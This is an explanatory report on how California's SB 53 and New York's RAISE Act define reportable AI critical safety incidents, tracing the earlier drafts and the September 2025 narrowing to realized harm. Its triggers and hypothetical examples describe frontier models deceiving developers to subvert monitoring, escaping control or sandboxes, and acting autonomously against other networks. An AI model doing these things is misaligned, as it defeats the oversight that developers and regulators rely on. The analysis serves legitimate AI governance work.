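# Which AI safety incidents must be reported under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

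## What the two laws require developers to report

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act require companies that build the largest AI models to tell a state agency when certain things go wrong. Both laws use the term "critical safety incident" for the events that must be reported, and almost everything about the duty depends on how each law defines that term. California's governor approved SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and the law has been in force since January 2026. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

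Both laws require more than incident reporting. The biggest developers must also publish a "frontier AI framework", which explains how they assess and manage the most serious risks, and every developer covered by the laws must publish a short transparency report with each new model. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, describes the purpose of SB 53 as producing evidence. Lawmakers do not yet know which rules would work, and the companies hold much of the technical knowledge, so the state requires them to disclose what they find and gives public bodies some power to check it.

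Both legislatures explained in their findings that incident reports were meant to tell authorities promptly of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". The definition of a reportable incident that they enacted is narrower than this aim, because most of it applies only after somebody has been hurt.

### Who has to report

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data, built for general output and adaptable to many different tasks, such as the models behind general-purpose chatbots. A frontier model is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or a hundred trillion trillion steps of arithmetic. Under the enacted text of SB 53 (*California SB 53 September 2025*, AGORA, 2025), this total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change that the developer makes to an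 earlier model, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the training into stages.

A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. The definition also covers computing power that the developer "intends to use", so a company can become a frontier developer before it finishes its first large model. A firm that lightly fine-tunes somebody else's model is probably not a frontier developer, because the definition depends on how much computing power the firm itself has used or plans to use. The drafting could be clearer on this.

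A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that have the same owner.

Both laws require every frontier developer to report safety incidents, regardless of revenue. Many of their other requirements, above all the published framework, apply only to large frontier developers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the analysis available to California legislators before the final votes, explicitly says that any developer of a frontier model must report.

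Whether a developer can be fined for failing to report an incident depends on its revenue. California's attorney general can sue only large developers over an unreported incident, for up to $1 million per violation. The penalty clause in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also applies only to large developers. A start-up with little revenue that trained a model above the computing threshold would still have to report incidents, but neither statute sets a fine if it doesn't.

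These thresholds may change. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This required review does not include the definitions of "critical safety incident" and "catastrophic risk".

### The four triggers

The definition of a critical safety incident is a list of four kinds of event, here called triggers, and any one of them is enough. California's list is in section 22757.11(d) of the Business and Professions Code. New York's is in section 1420(4) of the General Business Law, and the codified text in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) matches California's word for word. In plain terms:

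1. The weights trigger (California (d)(1), New York (4)(a)): someone without authorization gets into a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
2. The catastrophic-harm trigger (California (d)(2), New York (4)(b)): a "catastrophic risk", in the special sense set out below, comes true and does harm.
3. The loss-of-control trigger (California (d)(3), New York (4)(c)): loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
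4. The deception trigger (California (d)(4), New York (4)(d)): a frontier model deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, which is why their theft (called "exfiltration" in the statutes) is on the list of reportable incidents.

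The triggers for model weights, catastrophic harm and loss of control all require harm that has already happened. Only the deception trigger can require a developer to report an event that hurt nobody and damaged nothing.

SB 53's whistleblower protections, in section 1107 of the California Labor Code, include a second definition of "critical safety incident" that does not add to what developers must report. It is wider than the definition above because it covers foundation models of any size and its version of the weights trigger also counts damage to property. The definition helps determine which employees are protected, since the protections cover those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of such incidents.

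### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The catastrophic-harm and deception triggers both depend on the term "catastrophic risk". The two states again define it in the same words, at length, in section 22757.11(c) in California and section 1420(3) in New York.

The risk must be foreseeable and material. It must also be a risk that something a frontier developer does with a frontier model, whether building, storing, using or deploying it, will "materially contribute" to a disaster of a certain size. More than 50 people must die or be seriously injured, or property damage and losses must exceed $1 billion. Deaths and serious injuries seem to count toward a single total. Property may be tangible or intangible, so the destruction of valuable data could presumably count toward the $1 billion.

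All of the harm must come from a single incident. If a model contributed to thirty deaths in one accident and thirty in an unrelated one, the combined deaths would not meet the statutory definition of a catastrophe. It is less clear whether harm that builds up over time qualifies. If a model stole $2 billion through thousands of small frauds over a year, the frauds might or might not count as "a single incident", and neither legislature defined the term.

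In that incident, finally, the frontier model must be doing at least one of three things:

- helping someone, at the level of an expert, to make or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, where the conduct is either a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it (theft includes theft by false pretense);
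- evading the control of its developer or its user.

The condition about human oversight applies only to the cyberattacks and crimes. If a terrorist gets expert help with a pathogen from a model, the incident falls within the definition even if he asks every question himself. If a criminal gang directs a model step by step through an attack on a hospital network, the attack seems to fall outside the definition, however great the damage, because people are supervising the model's conduct. The exception is if the model also escapes someone's control during the attack.

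Both laws exclude certain risks. A risk does not count if it comes from information that people could already find, in substantially similar form, in a source other than a foundation model. A developer can therefore point to a textbook or a public website, but not to a rival company's chatbot that gives the same answer. Risk from lawful activity of the federal government does not count either, though this exclusion does not mention state or foreign governments. The laws also exclude harm that a frontier model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to it.

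Under the fourth carve-out, a fall in the value of equity does not count as damage to property (section 22757.16 in California, section 1423 in New York). If news of an incident cut a company's market value by $5 billion, none of that loss would count toward the $1 billion threshold.

Overall, the definition describes very large events. A single death can satisfy the weights trigger or the loss-of-control trigger, but the catastrophic-harm trigger involves a risk on the scale of a major industrial disaster. The deception trigger uses the same scale to measure how dangerous the model's behavior has shown it to be.

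### How a report reaches the state

In California, a frontier developer must send its report to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering the incident. The committee's synopsis gave the deadline as 15 days "of the incident", but the enacted text counts from discovery. The difference could be large for a theft or deception that goes unnoticed for months. New York's deadline is 72 hours.

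If a critical safety incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious physical injury, the developer must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours. This may be a police force or a public safety agency and need not be Cal OES. Section 22757.13, as codified and reproduced by Counsel Stack, makes the 15-day rule "subject to" this one. It does not specify whether a developer that has called the police within a day must still report to Cal OES, so a cautious developer would report to both.

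The 24-hour rule applies only to critical safety incidents, which are events that satisfy one of the four triggers. If a model put lives in imminent danger without satisfying any of them, neither reporting deadline would apply. For the triggers that require harm, the rule in effect covers cases where somebody has already been hurt and more people may be.

A report has four items:

- the date of the incident;
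- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a short and plain statement describing it;
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model, meaning use inside the company and not by customers.

The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) lists the same four items. Developers do not have to report the cause, the extent of the damage or what they have done since, although a developer that learns more may file an amended report. The second item requires the developer to apply the legal definition to its own case before the state sees anything. A developer that concludes that an event meets none of the triggers does not have to file a report.

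The state can also learn of such an event in other ways. Members of the public can report incidents through the same confidential online portal that developers use, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. Cal OES must review developers' reports and may review those from the public. SB 53 also encourages, but does not require, developers to report incidents involving models below the frontier threshold. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, large frontier developers must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These summaries are due even if no harm has occurred, but they contain the company's general assessment and need not describe any particular event.

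Nobody can obtain incident reports through a public-records request, because SB 53 exempts them from the California Public Records Act and the RAISE Act has a matching exemption. The California legislature's stated reason was that disclosing their contents could endanger the public or hamper the response to an incident. Cal OES or the attorney general may still share a report with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after "strongly" considering the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security.

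If the federal government adopts incident-reporting rules at least as strict as California's, Cal OES may designate them, and a developer may then follow those rules instead of the state's. New York's law allows the same but requires developers to send the state copies of their federal reports.

Beyond that, SB 53 guarantees only a yearly summary. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymized and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. Until the first report appears, there is no official count of the critical safety incidents developers have reported under SB 53, or of which triggers applied. New York's annual summaries begin in January 2028. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will produce them and must also include any changes to the law that it recommends. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney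 General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) identifies it as the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust.

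## Earlier definitions that counted raised risk, 2024 to summer 2025

The requirement that somebody be hurt was a late addition to most of the triggers. Between August 2024 and July 2025, legislators in the two states wrote three earlier definitions of a reportable incident, and all three covered some events that had harmed nobody. Under SB 1047, the California bill that preceded SB 53, and the RAISE bill as New York's legislature first passed it, reporting mostly depended on whether an event raised the risk of a disaster or gave evidence of a raised risk. The July 2025 version of SB 53 had no such general test. It made some events reportable whether or not they did damage, and others only if they did.

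### SB 1047 (2024)

In 2024, Senator Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 53, proposed a more ambitious bill, SB 1047. It would have required developers to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm, submit to yearly audits and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk. Both houses passed it in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

The text that reached him, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined an "artificial intelligence safety incident" as one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" by means of any of these:

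1. a model autonomously doing something that no user had requested;
2. the theft, malicious use, accidental release or "escape" of a model's weights, or unauthorized access to them;
3. a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, including those that limit who can modify the model;
4. unauthorized use of the model to cause or materially enable a critical harm.

An event counted only if it was on the list and also raised the risk of a disaster. The first item on the list, autonomous behavior without a request, was so broad that the risk condition was the main limit on what counted. For example, a coding assistant that tidied up a file nobody mentioned would fit the first item, but it would not have made a disaster more likely.

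"Critical harm" meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that a model carried out or gave precise instructions for. The same thresholds applied to harmful conduct by a model under limited human oversight, if that conduct would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence had a human done it. Other grave harms of comparable severity also counted. The bill put no number on "mass casualties".

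Developers had to report an incident to the attorney general within 72 hours of learning of it or of having enough facts to reasonably believe it had occurred. But the attorney general could seek a civil penalty only if the violation itself caused injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, so a developer that failed to report a harmless incident would mainly have risked a court order. The penalty for a first violation was capped at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training.

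The incident definition changed little on its way through the legislature. In June 2024, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) already described the same list and risk test, although the bill then required reports to go to a new Frontier Model Division. Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest models and applied stringent standards even to their most basic functions, as quoted in the same committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

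### New York's RAISE bill (June 2025)

The RAISE bill passed New York's legislature in June 2025 with large majorities. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) reproduces its definition of a "safety incident", which covered two cases. One was a "known incidence of critical harm", meaning a disaster that had already happened. SB 1047 and an earlier print of the RAISE bill on the New York State Senate's website had no equivalent, so under those texts even an actual catastrophe would have had to fit one of the listed kinds of event to count.

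An event also counted if it was one of four listed types and provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The four types were autonomous behavior, loss or theft of weights, failure of controls, and unauthorized use. The list follows SB 1047's so closely that the drafters presumably worked from it, but they widened the last item to cover any unauthorized use of a frontier model, whatever the user was trying to do.

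The risk test also changed. SB 1047 required that the incident increase the risk, while New York's wording required only that it be evidence that the risk was greater. Suppose a model breaks out of a sealed test environment, and engineers notice within minutes and repair the hole. The developer could argue that SB 1047 would not have required a report, because the episode led to a repair that left the world slightly safer. It would be harder to avoid reporting under the New York wording, because the breakout is evidence that the model is more capable or less controllable than the developer had thought.

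New York's definition of critical harm set a higher threshold than SB 1047's and covered fewer causes. It required the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through a model committing what would be a crime "with no meaningful human intervention". SB 1047's definition also covered a cyberattack that people directed using instructions from a model, which New York's did not.

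The duty applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. They had 72 hours to report an incident to both the attorney general and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. The report needed only the incident's date, the reasons it qualified and a short description. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Unlike SB 1047's fines, they did not depend on whether the violation had hurt or endangered anyone.

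Some critics argued that even this much paperwork would distract a company during an emergency. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) doubted this in *RTFB the RAISE Act* and drafted a two-sentence sample report. It gives the date on which someone gained unauthorized access to the model and adds that the company is now more worried about future unauthorized access. He is right that a report could be this short, but his sample would probably not have been enough, because the bill required evidence of a greater risk of *critical harm*, and more break-ins are not a critical harm. The developer would also have had to explain how the break-in raised that risk, which is difficult because it requires judging within three days what an intruder could do with this particular model.

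### What the California Report recommended

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. In June 2025 it published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which has a chapter on "adverse event reporting". The term is common in medicine, where regulators collect reports of unexpected reactions to drugs and vaccines so they can spot patterns.

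The chapter favors a hybrid system in which developers must report incidents and users may. It also recommends that agencies with expertise in the relevant field receive the reports, and that the state use its existing regulatory powers where it can. It says the criteria for an incident should be broad enough to catch unforeseen sources of risk, and it cites systems in other industries that collect reports of near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. But it recommends starting with narrow criteria built around "a tightly defined set of harms", and warns that overly inclusive criteria elsewhere had risked burying useful reports among irrelevant ones.

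They had practical reasons for caution. Reports need staff to read them, and running the federal government's mandatory cyber-incident reporting is estimated to cost billions of dollars over ten years, though the authors thought the benefits were likely to be far greater. Some evidence on vaccine reactions also suggests that compliance can be poor even where reporting is mandatory, so the authors proposed safe harbors or other incentives.

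The narrow scope was meant to be temporary. Agencies would review the reports they received and revise the criteria, and the proposal suggested that legislators consider authorizing them to expand the scope. California's data-breach law was one precedent, since the legislature has expanded it several times as new threats appeared.

A reader could cite this chapter for or against a realized-harm requirement. The phrase "tightly defined set of harms" suggests that an event is reportable only after harm occurs. The passages on near misses and unforeseen risks suggest that harm isn't required, as does the chapter's description of reportable events as realized harm "or other unintended/detrimental outcomes".

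### SB 53 in July 2025

Until that summer SB 53 had dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Wiener's amendments of 8 July added incident reporting, and Encode AI (2025), an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, announced the amendments as codifying the working group's recommendations. Wiener agreed to more changes at a committee hearing on 16 July, and the Assembly amended the bill again the next day, according to LegiScan. With the changes that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed for that hearing, a "critical safety incident" was any of five things:

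1. unauthorized access to a foundation model's weights, or unauthorized modification or exfiltration of them;
2. harm done when a catastrophic risk comes true;
3. loss of control of a foundation model, if it kills or injures someone or if property is damaged or lost as a result;
4. a foundation model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this;
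5. a model reaching, for the first time, a danger threshold that the developer had set in its own safety protocol.

The first four closely resemble today's triggers, but the weights and deception triggers had no condition about harm or risk. The fifth, new on 16 July, would have required developers to tell the attorney general when a model crossed a threshold they had chosen themselves, even if nothing had gone wrong. The committee pointed to documents in which developers already discussed such thresholds. Google, for instance, had disclosed that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model had passed an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks.

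In some respects this was the broadest of the three definitions, because it covered every foundation model that a large developer owned, including small ones. Read literally, it counted an engineer accessing the weights of a minor research model without permission as a critical safety incident. The working group had warned about this sort of noise.

On loss of control, however, the July text of SB 53 was the narrowest of the three bills, because it counted such an event only if it did damage. Suppose a model ignored its instructions, broke into another company's network and left without damaging anything. SB 1047 and the RAISE bill both listed autonomous behavior, so the developer would have had to report the break-in if it met the risk test. Under the July text, the developer would have had to report it only if the model had also deceived the developer. The committee nevertheless told its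 members that SB 53 and the RAISE bill "similarly define" risks and critical incidents. The two bills were more alike in the size of the harms they covered than in the events they counted.

The 8 July version defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The committee's amendments lowered the casualty threshold to more than 50. The harm could arise from a single incident, "scheme, or course of conduct", so a year of small frauds could have qualified if they belonged to one scheme. It also had to involve a "dangerous capability", such as the capacity to "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack, which would have included attacks that people directed. These thresholds mattered less than they do now because the deception trigger did not yet refer to catastrophic risk.

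The committee stated what it had taken from the California Report. Large developers had to report to the attorney general within 15 days and members of the public could report if they wished, which is the hybrid system the working group had recommended. When the committee added a yearly public summary of the reports, it quoted the passage about near misses. The bill's supporters also claimed that the definition followed the working group's advice. In a letter included in the California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis from early September, they praised the bill for establishing "a tightly defined set of critical safety incidents". The working group had written "harms", not "incidents", and the difference matters because the theft of a model's weights is an incident even if it never causes harm.

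Wiener did not adopt the suggestion that an agency might widen the reporting criteria as it learned from the reports. The July text let the attorney general update the definition of "large developer" but not the definition of "critical safety incident."

### Stolen weights, and nobody hurt

Suppose a developer discovers on a Monday that an outsider copied the weights of its best model two weeks earlier. The developer and the model are large enough for any of the three texts to apply. The theft has hurt nobody, and there is no sign that the thief has used the model.

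Under SB 1047 the developer would very likely have had to report by Thursday. Theft of weights was on the bill's list, and there is usually a strong case that it increases risk. A developer can monitor requests and ban suspicious users only while the model runs on servers it controls. A thief can run the copy elsewhere and retrain it to remove its safeguards. If the developer's own tests had found that the model could help build a weapon, it would have struggled to deny that the theft made a critical harm more likely. The developer might have concluded that it did not have to report the theft if the tests had found the model incapable of anything that serious.

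The RAISE bill would have led to the same deadline and probably the same answer, but its definition of critical harm complicated the case. The definition excluded harm by an "intervening human actor", such as a thief, unless several conditions held, including that better design, security or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated the harm. A developer could therefore have argued that its security was as good as could reasonably be expected, so nothing the thief did would legally be a critical harm and the risk of critical harm had not increased. Reporting the theft would have come close to admitting that its security was inadequate. The drafters probably did not intend this, and a court might have rejected the argument, but it would have given a reluctant company a reason not to report.

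The July version of SB 53 clearly required the developer to report any exfiltration of a model's weights, whatever the model could do and whoever had taken them. The developer had 15 days to report the theft, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if it put anyone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The legislature changed this in September 2025 by limiting some categories to incidents "that actually result in harm", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's summary of the amendment.

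### What the definitions left vague

Neither SB 1047 nor the RAISE bill explained how a developer should show that risk had increased. The word "demonstrably" suggests that suspicion alone would not have been enough, but nobody can measure the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. In practice, a developer would have had to reason from its own earlier assessments of the model's capabilities and safeguards. A company that had tested its model thoroughly would have had more evidence of increased risk, and so more to report, than one that had done little testing.

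The bills also set no minimum increase in risk, so read literally, even a slight increase would count. They did not specify a baseline for measuring the increase either. This makes the repaired breakout a hard case under SB 1047, because the risk rose for a few minutes and then fell, perhaps to below its starting level.

The deadline clauses made the standard of proof even less certain. The 72 hours could start once a developer reasonably believed that an incident had occurred, and the definition of an incident included the increase in risk. So apparently the developer needed only a reasonable belief that the risk had demonstrably increased, and it is hard to say how much evidence that required.

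Several of the listed events were also unclear. Neither bill defined a "critical failure" of controls or specified whether requests from an employee testing a model inside the company counted as requests from a "user". The July version of SB 53 did not apply the risk test to stolen weights or deception, but it left "loss of control" and "deceptive techniques" undefined.

Industry opponents did complain about vagueness, but in a different term. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group whose letter appears in the California Legislature's September analysis, argued that SB 53's "catastrophic risk" was too subjective and that companies might be investigated for what a model could enable rather than what it had done. This was a weak criticism of SB 53's incident reporting, because the July definition applied the term only to harm that had already happened and to thresholds that developers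 would set for themselves. The complaint fits the RAISE bill better, because a fine of up to $10 million could depend on whether an event was evidence of increased risk, and the bill gave no agency the power to issue rules on what counted as such evidence.

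## Why California narrowed most triggers to realized harm, September 2025

The July definition of a critical safety incident lasted seven weeks. The Assembly amended SB 53 on 2 September 2025 and again on 5 September, according to LegiScan, and the amended version became law. Under the new text, a developer need not report the theft of a model's weights unless it results in death or bodily injury. The official explanation mentions opposition concerns only in general terms. Industry groups' complaints about the July definition suggest a likely reason for the change, but nobody involved appears to have explained publicly who asked for it or why the drafters chose this remedy.

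### The words that changed

The table compares the September definition with the July version that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) printed for its hearing on 16 July.

| Trigger | July 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Unauthorized access to a foundation model's weights, or unauthorized modification or exfiltration of them | The same events, but only for a frontier model and only if death or bodily injury results |
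| Catastrophic harm | Harm when a catastrophic risk comes true | The same words, with a narrower definition of catastrophic risk |
| Loss of control | Loss of control of a foundation model that causes death, bodily injury, or damage to or loss of property | Frontier models only, and property no longer counts |
| Deception | A foundation model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this | Frontier models only, and the deception must show materially increased catastrophic risk |
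| Danger threshold | A model reaches, for the first time, a threshold in the developer's own safety protocol | Deleted |

The model-weights trigger changed most, gaining the condition "that results in death or bodily injury". The Business Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, still quoted the July wording in a letter of 21 August (BSA, 2025). The San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet that investigated the amendments, dates the new condition to 5 September.

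The loss-of-control trigger already required harm in July, and the September amendments narrowed the kinds of harm that count. If a model escaped its developer's control and wiped a hospital supplier's databases, at a cost of $40 million, the July text would have required a report, but the September text requires one only if somebody is hurt. The loss is far below the $1 billion in the definition of catastrophic risk.

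That definition also lost July's references to schemes and courses of conduct, and to models that merely assist in a cyberattack. These cuts narrowed the catastrophic-harm trigger, though its own wording did not change.

The deception trigger gained a condition about risk but still requires no harm. California removed the danger-threshold trigger, which also required no harm. Large developers must still describe their thresholds in their published frameworks and summarize their risk assessments when they release a model. But under the July text, a company would have had to tell the state within 15 days that its model had crossed a threshold, even if it never released the model. The nearest substitute is the confidential summary of internal-use risks that large developers send to Cal OES.

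### The official explanation

In its analysis for the 11 September hearing on the amended bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed thirteen changes that had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". One reduced "certain categories of critical safety incidents to those that actually result in harm". The committee gave no separate reason for this change.

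The plural "categories" is puzzling, because only the weights trigger gained a harm condition. The committee may also have been thinking of the loss-of-control trigger, from which the amendments removed property damage, but that trigger had always required harm. The list omits the deletion of the danger-threshold trigger.

Elsewhere the analysis repeats passages from July that no longer fit the bill well. The committee still described the purpose of reporting as identifying potential harms and mitigating them "before escalating into catastrophes". It still used the discovery that a model had helped develop a bioweapon as its example of an incident that developers must report urgently. Under the September text, that discovery would not by itself be a critical safety incident, because nobody has yet been harmed. The July text did not clearly cover it either, although the danger-threshold trigger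 might have covered the underlying capability. The amendments had gone into print late the previous week, and the committee may not have had time to rethink this part of its analysis. It warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

### What supporters and opponents asked for

The advocacy groups Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill. In a letter on 7 August, Encode (2025) and its co-sponsors urged the Assembly Appropriations Committee to pass the July version. Staff from the Future of Life Institute, Redwood Research and other AI safety organizations also signed. The signatories argued that incident reports would add to the evidence about risks that companies were managing without having to tell the public, and that the cost to the state was small compared with the harm the bill might prevent. They considered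 the July definition already narrow, so they presumably saw no need for a harm condition.

Anthropic was the only large developer to support the bill publicly. In a letter, it wrote that the bill would formalize what it and other companies already did, and that without such a law, competition might push companies to cut back on safety and disclosure. Anthropic listed incident reporting among the bill's merits but did not discuss which incidents should count.

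The Business Software Alliance, the Chamber of Progress, the Consumer Technology Association and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet opposed it unless it was amended. Much of their criticism had little to do with incidents. For example, the Consumer Technology Association told Newsom in August that the new audit requirement was unworkable and the definition of catastrophic risk too vague (CTA, 2025).

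BSA, which made the most specific complaint about the weights trigger, said a company would have to report a clerical error that briefly gave an employee access to a model's weights, even if the employee changed nothing. It predicted "over-notification" that would do nothing for safety. BSA also asked when the 15 days began, since a company might suspect an incident well before confirming it. It objected that reporting would take staff away from responding to the incident.

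In July, CalChamber and its allies had asked Wiener to "eliminate vague triggers" and give companies more time to investigate. They also argued that a developer could not report incidents involving a model that someone else had modified and was running. In September they acknowledged improvements but kept their position, and now wanted a 60-day right to correct violations and enforcement limited to material failures.

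No published letter from either side appears to have asked for a condition of death or bodily injury.

### Who asked for the harm condition

Unlike the harm condition, some of the other amendments closely match requests from CalChamber's coalition. In July, the coalition complained that the definition of catastrophic risk covered schemes and courses of conduct as well as single incidents. It also suggested excluding publicly available information and cases where the model's contribution was not material. The September text made all of these changes. It still counts theft by deception, which the coalition had wanted removed, but the resemblance is too close to be accidental.

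No one at the 11 September hearing specifically explained the narrower incident definition, according to the transcript published by CalMatters (2025). Wiener went through the main amendments, including the new revenue threshold, the lower penalty and the confidential treatment of internal risk assessments, but he did not mention the incident definition, and no legislator asked about it. Adam Billen of Encode testified that the amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and stakeholders to address "good faith concerns". The Assembly passed the bill on 12 September and the Senate passed it on 13 September.

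Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, told the San Francisco Public Press that the discussions had involved the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Anthropic had given technical assistance and Wiener had talked to TechNet. When the Public Press asked about the reasons for the amendments, Wiener could not recall many of the details, and a spokesperson wrote that the office was "unable to answer these questions". In a follow-up that December, the Public Press reported that it had also requested legislative records. The Senate Rules Committee released letters from organizations to other committees, but withheld any direct communications with Wiener's office under an exemption.

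In the same article, Sunny Gandhi of Encode said the bill protected fewer whistleblowers because companies had worried about bad publicity and leaks of trade secrets. Those worries apply less to incident reports, which companies write themselves and the state keeps confidential.

BSA's example of the clerical error is the likeliest explanation for why California narrowed the weights trigger, because it is the only documented objection that concerns harmless events under that trigger. But it does not explain why the amendment went so far. If no injury follows, a company doesn't have to report an employee's mistaken access, but it also doesn't have to report losing its best model to a foreign intelligence service.

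The drafters could have solved BSA's problem with a narrower change. California's data-breach law, section 1798.82 of the Civil Code, already excludes an employee's good-faith acquisition of personal information for the business's purposes, provided that the employee does not misuse the data or disclose it further. A similar exception would have exempted the clerical error and left theft reportable. The drafters could also have made stolen weights subject to the risk condition that they added to the deception trigger in the same round of amendments. They may have been in a hurry and picked the simplest words, or somebody in the negotiations may have specifically wanted harmless thefts excluded, but the public evidence does not show which.

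### Arguments for requiring harm

There may be good reasons to require realized harm for most triggers, even if nobody gave one at the time. The most obvious is clarity. A company can usually tell whether somebody has died, whereas the definitions in SB 1047 and New York's original RAISE bill would have required it to judge whether the chance of a disaster had gone up. Since companies can be fined for getting this wrong, it is fair for them to want a test they can apply.

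This is a good argument against a general risk test, but the July weights trigger did not have one, and adding a harm condition probably made that trigger less clear. The July version depended only on whether someone without authorization had accessed, changed or copied the weights, which security teams routinely determine. The September version also requires determining whether the incident caused harm, which may be much harder. After a theft, the developer cannot see what the thief does with the copy, so it may never learn whether the theft led to an injury.

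A stronger argument is that trivial reports waste everyone's time. Large companies make mistakes with access permissions, and the July text would have required them to report some of these mistakes even for small research models. Cal OES has to review every report a developer submits. In its analysis for the final floor votes, the California Legislature (2025) estimated the office's ongoing costs under the bill at perhaps the low millions of dollars a year, depending mostly on staffing.

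Still, the September amendments separately addressed much of this problem by limiting the triggers to frontier models. The Public Press counted five companies above the bill's revenue and computing thresholds: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. If each reported one permission error a week, Cal OES would receive 260 short reports a year. Some important reports might get less attention than they deserved, but a small office could read them all.

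Developers also have legal reasons to prefer a narrow definition. They can be fined for failing to report an event that the definition covers. A report may also become evidence against them if customers or shareholders later sue, and SB 53 lacks the kind of safe harbor that the governor's working group suggested.

Under the committee's July amendments, a company that unknowingly failed to report something harmless faced a fine of at most $10,000, and it could avoid the fine for a first violation by correcting it within 30 days of notice. The September text replaced these graduated fines with a single maximum of $1 million and dropped the right to correct violations. This gave companies more reason to want fewer reportable events. Another September change reduced that incentive by sending reports to Cal OES instead of the attorney general, who also brings the lawsuits.

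The state could also leak what it collects. CalChamber's coalition warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain the confidential summaries of internal risk assessments from Cal OES. The same could happen to incident reports, and a report that a company's model weights had just been stolen would interest other attackers. However, SB 53 requires only a short, plain description of the incident, so a company can report a theft without explaining how the thief got in. The legislature also kept the requirement to submit the summaries, which probably contain more sensitive material than most incident reports would.

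A defender of the harm condition could add that the state can learn of danger from whistleblowers before anyone is hurt. At the September hearing, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, pointed to the protections for employees who disclose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. But these protections cover only employees with responsibility for such risks, and the September amendments removed contractors. Relying on an employee's willingness to go to the attorney general is also a poor substitute for requiring the company to report.

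### Arguments against requiring harm

If injuries caused by stolen weights or uncontrolled models are rare, a law that requires reports only of injuries will produce very few. Suppose one in a hundred thefts of weights eventually hurts somebody, and the developer always finds out. On average, the state would receive its first report only after a hundred thefts. Until then, officials could not tell from the lack of reports whether companies were guarding their models well or had been lucky.

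This matters especially for SB 53 because its supporters defended it as a way to gather evidence. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project told the Public Press that "we don't really know what the harms are going to be". If so, it is odd to collect information about them only after they occur.

Near misses can supply some of the missing information. A break-in that fails at the last step reveals the same weakness as one that succeeds, and there are usually more failed attempts to study. But California would also have to change its report form to learn this much from them, because the form has no questions about causes or repairs. A hundred reports of exfiltrated weights would be useful for showing how often this happens and at which companies, but they would show little about how to prevent it.

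The most serious objection is that a report made only after someone is hurt comes too late to prevent that injury. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute told the Public Press that exfiltration was a "huge, huge red flag", since the later injuries follow from it. Once a thief has used the model to hurt someone, the authorities have missed their best chance to find the copy or warn likely targets, though a report can still help them limit further harm.

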